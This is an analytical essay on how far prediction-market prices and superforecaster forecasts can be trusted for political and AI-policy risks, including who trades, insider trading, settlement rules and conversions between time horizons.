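The price chart can show whether a small market's current price depends on a single bet. Averaging the last month's prices won't remove the bet's effect, because on average more than two-thirds of it remains after 30 days. If one trade moved the price from 12% to 23% on a day with no news, the planner should check whether the trader gave a reason in the comments. If not, 12% is probably the better starting point.

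## Who trades, and does their outlook skew the price?

A planner can spot a single careless bet on a price chart, but not an opinion that most of the traders share. If nearly everyone in a market expects AI to upend politics within a few years, or expects the worst of the Trump administration, that shared outlook may skew the price. How much of this trader skew to expect depends on who the traders are and which of them hold most of the mana.

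### Manifold's traders

A Manifold user surveyed other users and published the answers on a blog. The blog post *Survey Results Pt. 4* is undated, but some respondents mention ChatGPT, so they answered after November 2022. Most questions drew about 150 answers, all from volunteers. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by even more than the author had expected, and more of the respondents were male than an earlier user survey had suggested.

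The respondents' answers on philosophy suggest a link to the rationalist movement, the community around the forum LessWrong. One question was Newcomb's problem, in which you can take two boxes, one open and one closed, or only the closed one. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million only if a device that has never been wrong predicted that you would leave the open one behind. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards taking both boxes, while LessWrong's users mostly favour taking only the closed one. Among the Manifold respondents, 129 would take only the closed box, 13 would take both and 11 were undecided.

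The survey also asked for opinions on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Most respondents took the problem seriously but disagreed about how it would end. About ten estimated the probability that AI would kill everyone or cause a comparable disaster. Their answers ran from 2% to 90%, with roughly half at 20% or lower. So the traders seem to share an interest in AI more than a forecast. This shared interest can still skew the price of a market on nationalisation, which depends on whether traders expect AI to become powerful enough for a government to want control of it. Traders who answered 2% and 90% may both expect that.

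Other evidence is more anecdotal. In a discussion on Manifold, one user guessed that at least half of the trending questions were about AI. Another said that many early users came from LessWrong, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is known for warnings about AI and trades on Manifold. Manifold also has ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. According to *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, grants from funders close to the movement paid for the donations that users made with their mana, and most of the money went to the movement's mainstream charities. Traders' occupations are largely guesswork, though one survey respondent mentioned working with AI.

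A survey like this counts each respondent equally, however much mana they bet, and people who fill in a long questionnaire about Manifold are probably more attached to the site than the average trader. It is good enough to show that the traders aren't a cross-section of the public, but not to measure how far off any price is.

### Polymarket's users are different

*Who Reports Using Polymarket?* (Huang and Dahlke, 2026) analysed a survey of 1,000 American adults conducted from 13 to 18 May 2026. It found that 15.7% reported using Polymarket at least a little (95% confidence interval 13.3% to 18.1%).

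| Group | Share reporting any use |
|---|---|
| Democrats | 16.8% |
| Republicans | 18.0% |
| Independents | 10.8% |
| Men | 17.7% |
| Women | 14.2% |
| Aged 18–29 | 23.0% |
| Aged 30–49 | 23.5% |
| Aged 50–64 | 6.5% |
| Aged 65 or older | 7.0% |
| Black respondents | 30.4% |
| Hispanic respondents | 20.1% |
| White respondents | 11.4% |
| High-school education or less | 19.6% |
| Four-year or postgraduate degree | 12.8% |
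| Household income under $50,000 | 19.9% |
| Household income of $150,000 or more | 9.4% |

The two parties are almost level, and the gap between men and women is small. If the survey is right, Polymarket's users are far more politically balanced than Manifold's.

The 15.7% may be too high, however. Verasight's *Nearly nine in ten have never traded on event-contract platforms* (2026) reports that only a little over one in ten of another 1,000 adults, surveyed in March, had ever traded on Kalshi, Polymarket or a similar platform. The difference may arise partly because some people use Polymarket without betting, or because the platform grew between March and May. Careless answers could also contribute. If 5% of respondents had picked one of the five answers at random, four-fifths of them would have claimed some use. They would make up 4% of the sample and a quarter of the reported users. Careless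 answers might also help explain why only 49.0% of the users got a basic civics question right, compared with 82.5% of everyone else.

Some users also trade far more than others. Pew Research Center (2026) tracked 11,989 active Polymarket accounts for six weeks from early May. About a quarter made fewer than 10 trades, while 11% made 1,000 or more. Pew describes the average trader as spending a little over $600 and losing less than $2. A survey gives a person with nine trades the same weight as one with thousands, so even a perfect survey of users couldn't show whose opinions the price reflects.

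### How a few traders can correct the rest

Polymarket's prices are surprisingly good if half its users really can't answer a basic civics question. The usual explanation comes from the Iowa market on the 1988 presidential election, where traders bought contracts that paid 2.5 cents for each percentage point of the popular vote a candidate won. The economist Robert Forsythe and his co-authors found that many traders bet on the candidate they hoped would win. The prices still came closer to the result than the polls did. The researchers concluded that a minority of traders without this bias had set the prices.

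The price depends on whoever is willing to make the next trade, not on the average participant. Economists call these people marginal traders. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) write in *Prediction Markets* that efficient markets in general don't need everyone to be rational, as long as rational traders make the marginal trade. They also report that in the final week before the four US presidential elections from 1988 to 2000, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets were off by about 1.5 percentage points on average for the two main parties' vote shares, compared with 2.1 for the last Gallup poll.

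This only works if there are enough unbiased traders and if they have both the funds and a reason to bet against everyone else. The funds can be a demanding condition. Suppose that 16 of a market's 20 traders put the chance of a government takeover at 30%, while the other four correctly put it at 5%. If they all have the same wealth and logarithmic utility, the price is their average belief:

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%

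When traders have unequal wealth, the price is their average belief weighted by wealth. The four would need 96% of the mana to bring the price down to 6%, though bolder traders would need less. Someone who cared only about expected profit would keep betting until the price reached 5% or they ran out of mana.

Iowa also had the advantage that supporters of George Bush and Michael Dukakis pulled prices in opposite directions, so the marginal traders only had to correct the bias that remained. Hopes and fears about AI don't cancel in this way. A market on the nationalisation of an AI laboratory attracts people who think a great deal about that kind of event, and there may be no equally keen group pushing the price the other way.

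### Does a small market have enough of them?

On Polymarket, about 3% of accounts generate most of the information that makes prices accurate, according to 2026 research that Huang and Dahlke cite. Nobody knows the share on Manifold. It may well be higher because the site attracts people who forecast as a hobby, so the table also shows the result for 10%. The table assumes that traders end up in markets at random.

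| Market | Traders | Chance of no such trader, if they are 3% | If they are 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade of Taiwan | 5 | 86% | 59% |
| Nationalisation of a major laboratory | 9 | 76% | 39% |
| Invasion of Taiwan before 2027 | 24 | 48% | 8% |
| Delay or suspension of the 2026 midterms | 42 | 28% | 1% |
| US control of OpenAI | 88 | 7% | under 0.1% |
| Invasion of Taiwan before 2030 | about 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

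Good traders look for wrong prices, so they should be more likely to trade in a badly priced small market than if they chose markets at random. But they also look for bets worth their time, and a tiny market offers little to win.

Mana may not end up with the best forecasters either. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, written in 2024 by a long-time user, lists several ways to get rich on the site without forecasting. Users earn mana by asking questions that others enjoy, or by setting themselves tasks and betting that they will complete them. Many markets stay open after the answer is public, so people who see the news early can profit from those who see it later. Some people run several accounts, and a few of the site's highest earners of all time did this. A count of 20 traders may therefore represent fewer than 20 people.

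The post's most worrying example is a handful of markets on whether AI will cause human extinction. Nobody would be left to collect if the answer were YES, so anyone who wants more mana should buy NO. But a few very rich users have held some of these prices where they want them, at an almost certain loss, apparently to draw attention to the risk. In these cases, the traders with the strongest opinions outbid the unbiased ones and set the price.

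This is one user's account, with no figures on how unequally mana is distributed, and Manifold has closed some of the loopholes. Real-money markets are also very unequal. The top 1% of Polymarket accounts take about three-quarters of all gains, according to other work cited by Huang and Dahlke. Inequality makes prices more accurate when the richest traders are the best forecasters, but less accurate when they are rich for other reasons, and there are more such reasons on Manifold than on real-money markets.

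Even a skilled trader with plenty of mana needs a reason to trade, and correcting a low price that is still too high often means risking hundreds of mana for years to win a few dozen. Of the markets in the table, only the longer one on Taiwan clearly has enough traders and mana for the Iowa explanation to be plausible, though the OpenAI market may also have enough.

### Signs of skew in the prices

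The closest thing to a test of partisan skew on Manifold is a market where users bet on whether the site would forecast the 2024 American elections more accurately than Polymarket. The market's creator noted that Polymarket had given Donald Trump better odds than Manifold had in basically every swing state, and Republicans better odds in the Senate races. Manifold's forecasts looked good, though not as good as Polymarket's.

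One would expect that if a mostly Democratic group of traders had underrated Trump, but also if Polymarket's traders had overrated him and got lucky. Trump won all seven swing states, but the same national swing helped decide all of them, so they amount to little more than one observation. Another user complained that Manifold reacted far too slowly on election night, which is a separate problem from political bias.

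A proper test would collect settled markets whose outcomes favour one party and check whether those events happened more or less often than their prices implied. By the formula used earlier for low prices, a researcher would need about 560 independent markets to tell whether events priced at 25% really happen 20% of the time. Zitzewitz's *Are Prediction Markets Politically Biased?* (2026), a working paper from October, addresses the wider question of political bias.

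For the political risks that AI strategists care about, the likely direction of any skew is easier to guess than its size. Democrats probably think it more likely than Republicans do that the Trump administration would suspend an election. If Democrats put the chance at 8% and Republicans put it at 1%, and the price matched the average belief, the price would be 4.5% in a market with equal numbers of both, all equally wealthy. With three Democrats for every Republican, it would be 6.25%. The difference is only 1.75 percentage points, but it makes the risk look almost 40% larger.

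The larger group of traders may be right, so a lopsided market isn't necessarily wrong. A planner who marks down every price that Democrats might like to believe adds a bias of their own. The partisan lean justifies a small correction at most, mainly on questions where the parties disagree sharply, and an invasion of Taiwan isn't obviously one of them.

Skew from traders' views on AI is harder to test for, because most people who follow AI closely enough to bet on it already have a view of how fast it will advance. Ideally, we would compare them with traders who have no such view, but such traders are rare.

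### Insiders have little reason to bet mana

This year a few people seem to have bet on information that no forecaster could have worked out. Federal prosecutors allege that a Special Forces master sergeant won more than $400,000 on Polymarket by using classified knowledge of the operation to remove Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The soldier has pleaded not guilty, as Credible's *Prediction market statistics* notes.

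*Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investigation by a nonprofit, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, that suggests insider trading is common. Its researchers looked for bets of at least $2,500 at odds of 35% or less, typically from new accounts that cashed out and disappeared. They identified 566 accounts, including 152 that had bet on military markets, won 97.2% of the time on average, and made $8 million in all. Ordinary bettors should win about a third of the time at best at such odds. The description doesn't make clear whether the researchers picked the accounts partly because they won, which would weaken the comparison, but it would take a great deal of selection to explain a 97.2% win rate.

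Legal or not, trading on secret information puts that information into the price. Other bettors notice these trades and copy them. Hours before the United States began bombing Iran, one of the suspicious accounts bet on military action, and two imitators followed with bets of $200,000 and $100,000.

On Manifold, the same knowledge is worth almost nothing. Suppose an employee of an AI lab knew that the government was about to nationalise the lab. In a constant-product market with y × n = 10,000 and a price of 23%, buying YES until the price reached 99% would cost about 940 mana and earn a profit of about 173. That profit would have been worth less than $2 at the exchange rate when Scott Alexander ran his manipulation test, and the employee couldn't have withdrawn it. Few people would risk losing their job or going to prison for that.

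Manifold's users generally accept insider trading, so its prices do reflect harmless secrets. For example, a user who worked on AI kept betting that the statement on extinction risk would appear. Companies have also benefited from letting insiders trade. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe an internal market at Siemens, the German engineering company, where employees correctly predicted that a software project would miss its deadline while the official planning tools still showed it could be on time. But Siemens invited its insiders to trade, and they traded for real money.

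The lack of insiders on Manifold matters most in the last days before an event. If its price on a strike or an invasion hasn't moved, that is only weak evidence that nothing is about to happen, and a planner who needs a warning that week should also check Polymarket. The lack of insiders matters less for a question that settles in 2030, because the officials who will make the decision may not yet know what they'll decide.

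### When traders and strategists read the same things

Many people who plan AI policy read LessWrong, Astral Codex Ten and the Effective Altruism Forum, and many Manifold traders seem to read them too. A market price of 21% may therefore add little support to a strategist's own estimate of 20%, since both could easily come from the same few essays.

For example, the OpenAI market jumped after Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* came out. A strategist who raised their own estimate after reading the essay, then checked the market for a second opinion, would mostly have been getting Aschenbrenner's opinion again.

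Counting the same argument twice can badly distort a forecast. Suppose a strategist starts at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and an essay persuades them to move to 15%, which multiplies the odds by about 3.4. The market's traders also start at 5%, read the same essay and move to 15%. If the strategist treats the market's move as new evidence and multiplies the odds by 3.4 again, they end up at 37%. But both moves came from the same essay, so the strategist should stay at 15% if the essay justified the first move.

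More traders don't solve this. The adjustment used earlier for linked markets also applies to people. If any two traders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, then 20 traders provide as much information as 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent opinions. A thousand traders provide just under 2, and adding more never raises the total above 2. The size of the longer Taiwan market therefore protects it much better from careless bets than from a shared mistake.

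Agreement is just as hard to interpret outside AI. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, traders on TradeSports could bet on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power by the end of June. Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared the market price with a journalist's running estimate of the chance of war and with the price of oil, and found that all three moved together. They presented this as a fairer benchmark for a market than a simple reading of the polls. The match suggests that the traders were keeping up with the experts, but the traders, the journalist and the oil dealers were all following the same news and could all have been wrong if it had been misleading.

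A strategist can learn something about a market's traders before deciding how much weight to give its price. The comments often show what the traders have been reading, and the price chart shows which events they reacted to. It also helps to write down an estimate, with reasons, before looking at the price. If the traders' arguments are already among those reasons, their agreement adds very little. If a commenter has read a draft bill or a Chinese-language source that the strategist hasn't, even a market of a dozen people may be worth an hour's attention, though more for the comment than for the price.

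## Does the market settle on the event that matters?

An accurate price can still mislead a planner, because it is the chance that a particular contract will pay out, and the contract may not match the event the planner cares about. Some mismatch is hard to avoid, because traders need an outcome that somebody can check. Wolfers and Zitzewitz give the example of Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Exchanges offered contracts on whether anyone would find the weapons by a certain date, but not on whether they existed.

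### Stopping chip exports without an invasion

China could cut off Taiwan's chips without invading. Whether a market would then settle as YES depends on its rules, which vary a lot. Manifold's market on an invasion before 2030 requires troops on Taiwan. Polymarket's rules, reproduced in Accrue's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?*, cover any offensive meant to control part of Taiwan's territory, including inhabited outlying islands. The rules of a Polymarket blockade market, also reproduced by Accrue, exclude customs delays, signal jamming and ships that reroute by choice. RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island* covers three kinds of attack, but only over the next six months.

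| China's action | Manifold, invasion | Polymarket, invasion | Polymarket, blockade | RAND, any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lands an army on the main island | Yes | Yes | Only if it cuts off access | Yes |
| Seizes only Kinmen, an outlying island | No | Yes | No | No |
| Enforces a full blockade | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Delays ships with customs inspections | No | No | No | Probably not |
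| Disables the chip factories by sabotage or cyberattack | No | No | No | Probably not |

The last three actions could all interrupt chip exports, but the Manifold market would settle as NO for each. Seizing Kinmen would leave the factories running, yet Polymarket's invasion market would settle as YES.

Suppose that over the same period the chance of an invasion is 7%, the chance of a blockade or quarantine without an invasion is 6%, and the chance of sabotage alone is 1%. The risk to chip exports is then up to 14%, twice the chance of an invasion. A planner can't get this total by adding up Manifold's prices, because its 10% for a blockade covers blockades that come before any invasion, and some of those would lead to an invasion that the invasion market already counts.

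Traders don't always know the rules either. In the comments on Manifold's longer invasion market, one asked whether a massive, successful blockade would count, and another complained that the uncertainty made it hard to work out a fair price. The 35% may therefore include some blockade risk.

A market may define even the word "invade" more narrowly than people expect. In January 2026 American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, and the US government announced that it would run the country. According to Astral Codex Ten, Polymarket defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela" and settled its invasion market as NO. The Taiwan market's rules use almost the same words, so a Chinese raid that captured Taiwan's president might not count as an invasion.

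### What counts as a takeover of an AI laboratory?

The range of possible government actions is even wider here. In June 2026 Donald Trump said the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI's proposal for a 5% government stake would also cover other leading AI companies.

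Such a deal would make the state a shareholder without giving it control. It might not even settle a market about equity stakes. The creator of Manifold's *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta* says they are unsure how to treat complex ownership, and wouldn't count shares held by a fund in which the government invests.

Three other Manifold markets offer four different contracts on Anthropic. *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has one for "hard" nationalisation, meaning majority ownership or comprehensive control, and one for "soft" nationalisation, which needs only certain combinations of federal oversight. *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* requires the power to manage the company or overrule its leaders. *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* also covers successful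 pressure on the chief executive.

| | Hard | Soft | Functional control | Control or pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 25% | 50% | 14% | 23% |
| Deadline | start of 2030 | start of 2030 | end of 2027 | start of 2030 |
| Government takes a 5% stake with no veto | No | No | No | No |
| Embeds officials with broad oversight and requires security clearances | No | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Forces the company to shut down | No | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |
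| Buys a majority of the voting shares | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Three of the contracts share a deadline, yet one costs twice as much as the other two. Differences in their definitions probably explain much of the gap, though the prices aren't from the same day and none of the markets has more than 23 traders. The soft contract's list of oversight measures mistakenly mentions only OpenAI, so read literally, the Anthropic contract could settle as YES because of something that happened to OpenAI.

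The word "nationalisation" leaves out most of the ways a government could lead AI development. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, reports forecasts of a government-led project to build highly advanced AI. The average chance was 14% for a consortium, 9% for a single private contractor, 4% for a government laboratory, 4% for a nationalised company and 3% for legal compulsion of a private company. These add up to 34%, and a market limited to nationalised companies would cover only 4 percentage points of that.

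The functional-control market would have settled as NO even if the Pentagon's supply-chain order had deprived Anthropic of its computing power, as Astral Codex Ten warned it might. The broader market could settle as YES if such threats consistently changed the chief executive's major decisions.

### Who decides the outcome?

On Manifold, a market's creator decides how it settles, often by personal judgement. Under Manifold's guidelines, moderators should correct a ruling that everyone agrees is wrong, but leave one that is defensible, "even if poorly". If the creator has left the site and the rules are ambiguous, three moderators must agree on an outcome. Otherwise they cancel the market and traders get their mana back. This rule matters more for a market that settles in 2030 than for one that settles next month, because the creator has more time to lose interest.

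Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains that Kalshi decides its own outcomes. A committee of its board can rule on disputes, and there is no independent appeal, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. In 2026 Kalshi had a $50 million market on whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader. After he was killed, Kalshi settled it under a special rule for deaths, according to Chepkova (2026), *‘Khamenei Out’ Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi*. Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets* reported that traders then sued, accusing Kalshi of using the rule to avoid paying them. A planner who wanted the chance of a change of leader by any route, including death, would have needed to read that rule first.

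On Polymarket's international platform, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, Polymarket accepts the proposed outcome. A first objection leads to a new proposal, and a second leads to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Each token carries one vote, and voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners. Voters therefore have a reason to choose whatever they expect the majority to choose, which is usually but not always the truth.

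*Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) describes a dispute over whether Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. About $12 million of contracts depended on the answer. When reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about the war in Iran, he said, "I have." Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one.

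From 29 March the price of YES climbed to 96.5% without any fresh news of a call, apparently because somebody with about a tenth of the UMA vote had announced a vote for YES. Polymarket then said there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market settled as NO. In the market's last days the price was a forecast of the vote, and a reader who took it as evidence about the phone call would have been misled.

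Two of the voters for NO also held bets on NO. Devor checked a random sample of 50 UMA votes and found that 36 included people with bets on the market being decided, all of whom voted in line with their bets. UMA's founder replied that these votes had not changed any outcome. Polymarket says that only 0.21% of its markets went to a vote over twelve months, but a loosely worded political market must be far more likely to go to a vote than a market on a football match.

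### The floor under low prices

A small chance of an odd ruling hardly affects a price of 40%, but it can make up most of a price of 2%. If p is the chance of the event, a the chance of a NO ruling when it happens, and b the chance of a YES ruling when it doesn't, then a fair price is:

price = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a is 10% and b is 1.5%. An event with a 0.5% chance should trade at 1.9%, and one with a 0.1% chance at 1.6%. The second event is one-fifth as likely, but the prices are nearly the same because both come mostly from the 1.5% chance of a wrong YES. At a true chance of 20%, the two kinds of error almost cancel out and the price is 19.2%.

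Traders made this calculation in Manifold's market *China blockades Taiwan in 2025?* Its rules allowed a military exercise to count if it physically kept ships out of a main port and a listed source, such as Reuters or the New York Times, confirmed a blockade. When China held live-fire drills around the island on 29 and 30 December, one trader bought YES, starting at a price of about 2%. The trader didn't think the drills were a blockade, but thought the chance that the media would call them one was well above 2%. The market settled NO.

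### When a winning bet is worth nothing

Although wording can push a low price up, the payout can pull it down. If a nuclear war happens, a trader who bet on it may not survive to spend the mana, and Manifold may no longer exist to pay it out. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that a price can differ from the probability when the event changes how much traders value money.

Let v be the value of 1 mana if the event happens, relative to its value if it doesn't. A trader who cares only about expected value is willing to pay up to:

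price = p × v ÷ (p × v + 1 − p)

If the true chance is 10% and mana would lose half its value, the price should be 5.3%. If mana would become worthless, as in the Manifold markets on human extinction, the price should be zero however likely the event is. Possible cancellation has a similar effect. If there is a 20% chance that the site would void the market and refund everyone after an invasion, YES is worth the same as if mana would lose 20% of its value.

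For most political risks, v is probably not far below 1. Manifold would most likely survive a takeover of OpenAI, and a US-China agreement would not harm it. If v were 0.8 for an invasion of Taiwan, a price of 35% would imply a 40% chance. That would offset some of the upward bias in war prices, but a planner who had already adjusted a 5% price down to a 3% estimate would raise that estimate only to 3.7%. The payoff problem outweighs the upward biases only when the event would destroy the platform or most of the reasons for using it.

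Real-money markets can have the opposite bias because traders can use them as insurance, which they can't do with mana. A company that depends on Taiwanese chips would need cash most after an invasion, so it might buy YES as a hedge. If a dollar were worth twice as much to traders after an invasion as without one, a 10% risk would trade at 18%. In 2004, Wolfers and Zitzewitz thought most prediction markets were too small for such hedging, but Polymarket's invasion market has since reached $23.4 million in volume.

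### If A happens, how likely is B?

A strategist may want to know the chance of a war if the government nationalises a lab. Conditional markets estimate this kind of chance. People bet on whether there will be a war, and they get their money back if the government doesn't nationalise a lab. A price of 20% therefore means a 20% chance of war if the government nationalises one.

That does not mean A causes B. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious crisis between the United States and China, which would make both nationalisation and war more likely, and suppose nationalisation itself has no effect on the chance of war.

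| | Chance of this case | Nationalisation | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| No crisis | 80% | 5% | 2% |

The overall chance of nationalisation is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 12%. The chance of both nationalisation and war is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 2.48%. An accurate conditional market would therefore put the chance of war at about 21% (2.48 ÷ 12) if the government nationalises a lab and, by the same method, about 6% if it doesn't. Someone who hears that a lab has been nationalised would be right to worry more about war. But an official shouldn't conclude that nationalisation more than triples the risk, because leaving the labs alone wouldn't prevent the crisis.

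A common cause can also hide a real effect. Astral Codex Ten imagines an election in which a Democratic win would always add three percentage points more to economic growth than a Republican win. An oil discovery would raise growth whoever won and also help the Republicans win. The conditional markets would then show a Democratic advantage of only 1.4 points.

As a remedy, the blog proposes a second pair of markets, in which people forecast what the conditional prices will be on the day before the election. By then everyone will know whether there is oil, so the gap between those forecasts is the full three points. This works only for causes that traders can see by then. Governments also rarely announce the date of a nationalisation in advance, so there may be no equivalent of the day before the election.

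### Converting between horizons

Prices with different deadlines are hard to compare until they cover the same length of time. If the risk in each year is constant as long as the event hasn't happened, a chance P over T years becomes:

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 10% chance over four years is 1 − 0.9^(1/4), or about 2.6% a year. Dividing by four gives 2.5%, which is close enough, but this shortcut fails at high probabilities. A 78% chance over five years is 26% a year, while dividing by five gives only 16%.

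Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) gave a 20% chance before 2029, or 6 to 7% a year. Manifold gave 21% for OpenAI before 2030, or about 6% a year, and 23% for nationalising a major lab before 2029, or nearly 8% a year. The three forecasts are closer than one would expect given their different definitions.

The assumption of constant risk fails when the risk depends on a date. Nearly all the risk of a suspended midterm came before election day in November 2026, so a yearly rate would have been meaningless. The risk of a lab takeover may rise as AI becomes more powerful. If so, a four-year average overstates the risk in the first year and understates it in the last.

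Comparing prices for two deadlines can show how traders assume risk changes over time. Manifold's two invasion prices fit a steady risk of about 11% a year. But according to the shorter market's description, Xi wants the army to be capable of an invasion by 2027, which is a reason to expect less risk in 2026 than later. If the longer market's price is right, the 7% price for 2026 looks too high, though the two markets' definitions differ slightly.

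Constant risk is also a poor assumption when nobody knows whether there is a serious threat. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Beijing has decided to attack when it can, and an 80% chance that it never will. If it has decided to attack, an invasion is 50% likely over four years, so the overall chance of an invasion in that period is again 10%. But if those four years pass without an invasion, the chance that Beijing has decided to attack falls to 11%, and the risk over the next four years is only 5.6%.

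## Do superforecasters beat markets on political questions?

Superforecasters probably do beat markets on political questions that settle within a year. Much of their advantage comes from careful selection, and a market limited to equally good forecasters might do just as well. On events that are unlikely or years away, they have almost as little track record as markets do. By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems had caught up with superforecasters on short-term questions, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

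### The tournaments of 2011 to 2015

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics and checking them against what happened. The experts did barely better than random guessing, according to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Tetlock later got the chance to look for better forecasters in a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Research teams competed to forecast geopolitical events, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won.

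The project recruited thousands of people and scored their forecasts. At the end of each season, it moved the top 2% out of the main experiment to work separately as superforecasters. Their combined forecasts beat the intelligence community's by about 30%, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. Some people reach the top 2% through luck, but luck in one season doesn't help in the next, so strong results after selection are good evidence of skill.

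The 30% came from selecting forecasters, training them in probability, putting them in teams that could share information, and combining their answers with an algorithm that gave more weight to people with better records. A planner who asks one superforecaster for a number gets the benefit of selection and training, but not of the team or the algorithm.

Few planners could repeat the search themselves. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise well-resourced tournament designers to start with thousands of forecasters and at least 100 questions. In practice, a planner has to hire people someone else has already tested.

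### Is it better to ask people or let them trade?

Superforecasters are more skilled than most traders, but they also state probabilities instead of betting. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports a Good Judgment Project experiment that excluded superforecasters and tested the effect of this difference in method.

Researchers had more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. They randomly assigned them to prediction markets with order books or to prediction polls, in which people state probabilities directly and a formula combines them. Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets* reports that some poll forecasters worked alone and others in teams of up to 15. Traders competed on earnings and poll forecasters on Brier scores.

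Whether the polls or the market did better depended on how the researchers combined the poll forecasts. In both seasons, the market price was more accurate than a plain average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result by moving it away from 50%.

Suppose two people put the chance of a coup at 30% and two others put it at 10%. The plain average is 20%. If the two who said 10% have better records and each count three times as much, the average falls to (2 × 30 + 6 × 10) ÷ 8 = 15%. A common way to recalibrate is to raise the odds to a power above 1, as Le did with political prices on Kalshi. With a power of 1.5, 15% becomes about 7%. The reason is that people who each have part of the relevant information tend to give cautious answers, and the average of those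 answers is too cautious given what they know together.

A planner can apply the same correction to a market price, so some of the polls' advantage may come from the correction rather than from asking people directly.

The polls had their biggest advantage at the start of long questions, when a strategist most needs a forecast. That fits Page and Clemen's model, because poll forecasters don't have to tie up money.

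"Long" questions were relatively short in this tournament, though, because each season lasted ten months and most questions must have settled in less than a year. The markets were also much busier than a typical one on Manifold, since the experiment's 2,400 people could probably supply each market with hundreds of potential traders. A market with 15 traders and four years to run would presumably do worse against a good poll than these markets did, but nobody has tested this.

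Atanasov, Tetlock and two colleagues later tested whether the choice of forecasters matters more than the choice of method. This is the same study that found automated market makers more accurate than order books, and Robin Hanson, who had been on a rival team in the tournament, discusses it in his Overcoming Bias post *Elite-Only Financial Markets*. Small groups of elite forecasters did better than larger groups of ordinary ones, whether they traded or answered polls. There was no clear difference between markets and polls. So a planner should worry more about who is forecasting than about how the site collects the forecasts.

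A market price can also leave out information that its traders have. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) asked people who were trading on geopolitical events to state their probabilities as well. Combining these answers with the prices gave better forecasts than the prices alone. The traders' bets depended on their funds and appetite for risk, but they could state a belief without staking anything. On a small Manifold market, a planner could try the same thing by asking traders for their probabilities in the comments.

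### Metaculus against Manifold

Metaculus runs prediction polls that anyone can join. Its main forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent answers. Comparing it with Manifold therefore tests polls against play-money markets, with no hand-picked forecasters on either side.

A Metaculus employee compared Metaculus with Manifold on 64 settled yes-or-no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Averaged over the time each question was open on both sites, the Brier score was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold. Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64 questions, and the difference was far too large to attribute to chance. The gap of 0.023 is about the Brier score a forecaster would get by being 15 percentage points off on every question (0.15² ≈ 0.023).

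However, Metaculus had many more forecasters on the average question, and some of the Manifold markets had fewer than ten traders. If that difference explained the whole gap, Manifold should have done better on questions where it had more forecasts, but the employee saw no such pattern. Still, 64 questions are too few to rule out that explanation, especially since many were about the war in Ukraine and their outcomes were therefore linked. The person running the bot also used personal preference to pick the questions, which may not be typical of either site.

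Comparing the sites' overall scores makes the gap look much bigger. In 2024 Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.111 on its own questions, and Manifold reported 0.168 on its own. The difference, 0.057, is about two and a half times the difference on the matched questions. Metaculus chooses its questions more carefully and may have had easier ones, so a planner should use the smaller figure.

Astral Codex Ten's contest on forecasting the events of 2023 addressed crowd size more directly. A simple average of forecasts from as many people as Manifold had beat Manifold's prices. Metaculus also did better than Manifold.

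The groups were equal in number but may not have been equally skilled, since people who fill in a long list of forecasts for a contest may take more care than someone who places one bet in passing. The contest also covered only one year, and a single surprise could have affected many of the questions. Still, the plain average's win is striking, because a plain average had lost to the market in the Good Judgment Project's experiment. Manifold's markets had fewer traders than that experiment's and, unlike them, gave people several ways to get rich without forecasting well.

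### Can superforecasters improve on a price?

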